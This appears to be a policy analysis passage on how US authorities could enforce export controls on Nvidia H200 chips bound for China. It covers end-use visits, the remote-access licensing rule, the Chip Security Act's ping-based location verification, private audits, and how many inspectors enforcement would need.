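Electricity would be a useful test because a front company can rent an office and print invoices in a week but can't easily fake a large power supply. If each server held eight H200 chips, cost $300,000 and used 10 kilowatts, the companies would get about 8,300 servers for $2.5 billion. Together the servers would need 83 megawatts, not counting cooling. Even a company that claimed to run only a tenth of them would need a building with more than 8 megawatts of power.

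Still, if the servers spent a few weeks in a real data center before going to China, an officer who visited during those weeks would find everything in order. A front company could also call itself a distributor and name further customers, each of which would need another visit.

American prosecutors are looking into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, was involved in smuggling chips to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

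The November 2026 rule should help BIS find buyers to visit. When advanced chips need a license for Singapore, Malaysia or the three other countries the rule added, BIS will have an application naming the end user before the chips leave, and can ask for a pre-license check. But checks in these countries won't catch smugglers who mislabel the goods or ship them straight to China. In December 2025, for example, the Justice Department arrested two men in an investigation of a Houston-based ring that allegedly sent H200s and other chips to Chinese companies.

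### What the remote-access rule asks of data centers

A Chinese company can also rent chips that stay in another country. Large rentals of this kind now need a license under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect in November.

The exporter needs the license if it knows about this use when it ships the chips. The obligation can also arise after shipment, for example if a data center in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and then rents a large number of them to a Chinese company. In that case, the data center's owner or operator must get a license. Data centers that were already providing this much computing power when the rule took effect have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

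Data centers and exporters also have to investigate their customers, including anyone in the affected countries who indirectly owns or controls a customer. Otherwise, a Chinese company could avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

An officer could check whether a small data center has enough chips to break the rule. An H200 has a processing performance of about 15,800, so about 760 of them, or 95 eight-chip servers, would reach the rule's threshold of 12,000,000. If an officer counted 60 such servers in a hall in Johor, those servers could not exceed the threshold even if every customer were Chinese.

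The rule counts "linked data centers" together, meaning those that share resources and balance their workloads through a network. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether BIS would count them together. An officer in Johor might find only 60 servers and have no way to see that they are linked to 60 more in Jakarta.

Counting the chips in a large hall reveals little about who is using them. If the hall contains 5,000 chips and serves 40 customers, the officer would have to find out who each customer is, who owns that customer and how many chips it can use. A few large customers may have their own machines in locked cages, and an officer could count those machines. Ordinary cloud customers share machines, and the number of chips each one uses can change by the hour.

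The exception for "commercial recommender systems" is even harder to police. The rule doesn't require a license for computing power that online shops and social media companies use to recommend things. The exception would apply if Minglan rented 1,000 H200s in Johor to suggest products, but not if it used the same chips to train a general-purpose language model. To tell which use it was, the officer would need records of the jobs the chips ran and someone who could interpret them.

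BIS will therefore probably enforce this rule mostly through contracts, payment records and informants. It has some power over the operators because it can cut off data centers that want the next generation of American chips. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion, which gives their governments a reason to admit inspectors. A visit could still be a good way to collect documents and compare the operator's account with the equipment in the hall.

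The rule is in force but may change. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and industry is likely to object to the threshold and to how the rule combines linked sites. Congress may also put part of the policy into law. A defense bill published on December 8, 2026 would make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips, according to a former White House official quoted in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

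### Could the chips report where they are?

The same defense bill contains the Chip Security Act, which aims to make smuggled chips easier to find. One method the act allows is for chips to report their location. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, recommends a "ping-based" system, with physical inspections to follow up on suspicious results.

In such a system, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message over the internet. The chip answers with a digital signature that only it can produce, and the landmark measures how long this takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so the chip can be no farther away than

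150 kilometers × the response time in milliseconds.

If a landmark server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometers. That rules out China, which is more than 1,500 kilometers away. Real signals travel more slowly than light in a vacuum and take indirect routes, so the chip is usually much closer than 600 kilometers.

A smuggler can delay a chip's answer to a location check but can't make it arrive sooner than light allows. A longer delay enlarges the area where the chip could be, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that a suspiciously large area could warn regulators of tampering. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, and if smugglers extracted that key, they could have another device answer from the expected place.

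The method would work better for chips sold to Southeast Asia than for resales within China. A landmark in Shanghai could detect that Huating's servers had moved to Shenzhen, because their replies would take too long. But BIS would need a landmark near Suzhou that it could trust, and the Chinese government might not allow one. A landmark in Hong Kong would be less useful, because servers in nearby Shenzhen could delay their replies to seem as far away as Suzhou.

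Industry's main objection is that the technology may not work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives privately told him "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He had nothing from them in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

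Hoefer (2025) argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that the bill isn't viable and could do more harm than good. CSET expects the system to produce useful leads and impose costs on smugglers at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but warns that the system's shortcomings have received too little attention.

Location checks look worth testing because a landmark could contact the chips every day, while an officer sees a hall once. But a correct answer shows only that a chip is in roughly the right area, not who is using it, so location checks can't replace customer records under the remote-access rule.

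The bill is close to passing, but the House had not yet voted as of December 9, 2026. The House's final defense bill includes it, and Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott has approved its inclusion, according to The Business Times. The version that a House committee passed in March gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips. If the final bill keeps that deadline, many of the H200s now in Hong Kong could be running on the mainland before the requirement starts.

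### Private audits and reports

Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department could choose among several security mechanisms, so the act would not necessarily lead to electronic tracking. The March text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), also counts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as a security mechanism.

Private auditors would let BIS check more sites without hiring more officers. They could also stay for a week and bring engineers, which few officers can do. The main objection is that an auditor who depends on the data center or chip seller for future work has a reason to overlook problems. The January H200 rule already addresses this conflict of interest for the laboratories that test the chips. A laboratory must be American, have no financial stake in the companies involved and earn only its testing fee. BIS could apply the same standard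 to auditors.

It would be harder to get private auditors into China. MOFCOM's 2007 order covers investigations by foreign governments, so a private firm may not need the same permission. But if the firm sent its findings to BIS, MOFCOM could reasonably treat it as working for BIS. Chinese auditors would get in more easily, but they would find it harder to report something their government wanted to hide.

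An auditor could also inspect a site by video. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes video inspections as cheaper than visits but easier to fake, including with AI-generated video. It recommends saving on-site inspections for high-risk exports because they take so much labor.

Reports from the companies take even fewer resources. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would have required exporters to tell BIS about credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. BIS could also require Huating, as a license condition, to report each quarter which servers it has, where they are and who has rented them.

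Even a smuggler's false report gives BIS something to test. If Huating reported 50 servers in March and an officer found 30 in April, Huating couldn't claim that it had misunderstood the license. An American exporter also has more to lose than a shell company. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher, though Peters (2026) told Congress that this was too low to deter violations.

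### More visits and less notice

BIS could learn more from visits if companies didn't know when to expect them. Rehman, who has no legal background, criticizes the Chip Security Act because its "periodic" inspections don't have to be random or at short notice. A company that knows the date can borrow servers for the day or hide others. The criticism is fair, although moving thousands of servers is much harder than hiding a few boxes.

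In mainland China, BIS would need to compromise with MOFCOM. BIS might give the ministry a list of 20 data centers a month ahead and choose two of them on the morning of the visit. Each company would then have to keep its servers in place in case the officer came. There is no public sign that the two governments are negotiating anything like this.

The number of officers also limits how often they could return. The table assumes that officers keep up the 2025 average of 147 visits a year, spend a fifth of that time on AI chips, and need as much time for a large data center as for three ordinary companies.

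| Officers worldwide | All visits per year at the 2025 rate | AI data centers they could visit once a year | AI data centers they could visit every quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1,617 | 108 | 27 |
| 30 | 4,410 | 294 | 74 |
| 65 | 9,555 | 637 | 159 |

The row for 30 uses the minimum in the House bill that would expand the program, and the row for 65 uses Kessler's target for enforcement officials overseas, some of whom may not be Export Control Officers. The assumptions about time are guesses, so the table is only a rough guide. It suggests a larger corps could visit several hundred AI data centers a year, but far fewer if it visited each one quarterly.

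The worldwide totals don't solve the problem on the mainland. If the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong went to mainland data centers with 5,000 chips each, they would fill 120 sites. Officers in the two Beijing positions could make about 48 such visits in 180 days, leaving 72 sites unvisited, even if they did nothing else and MOFCOM approved every request.
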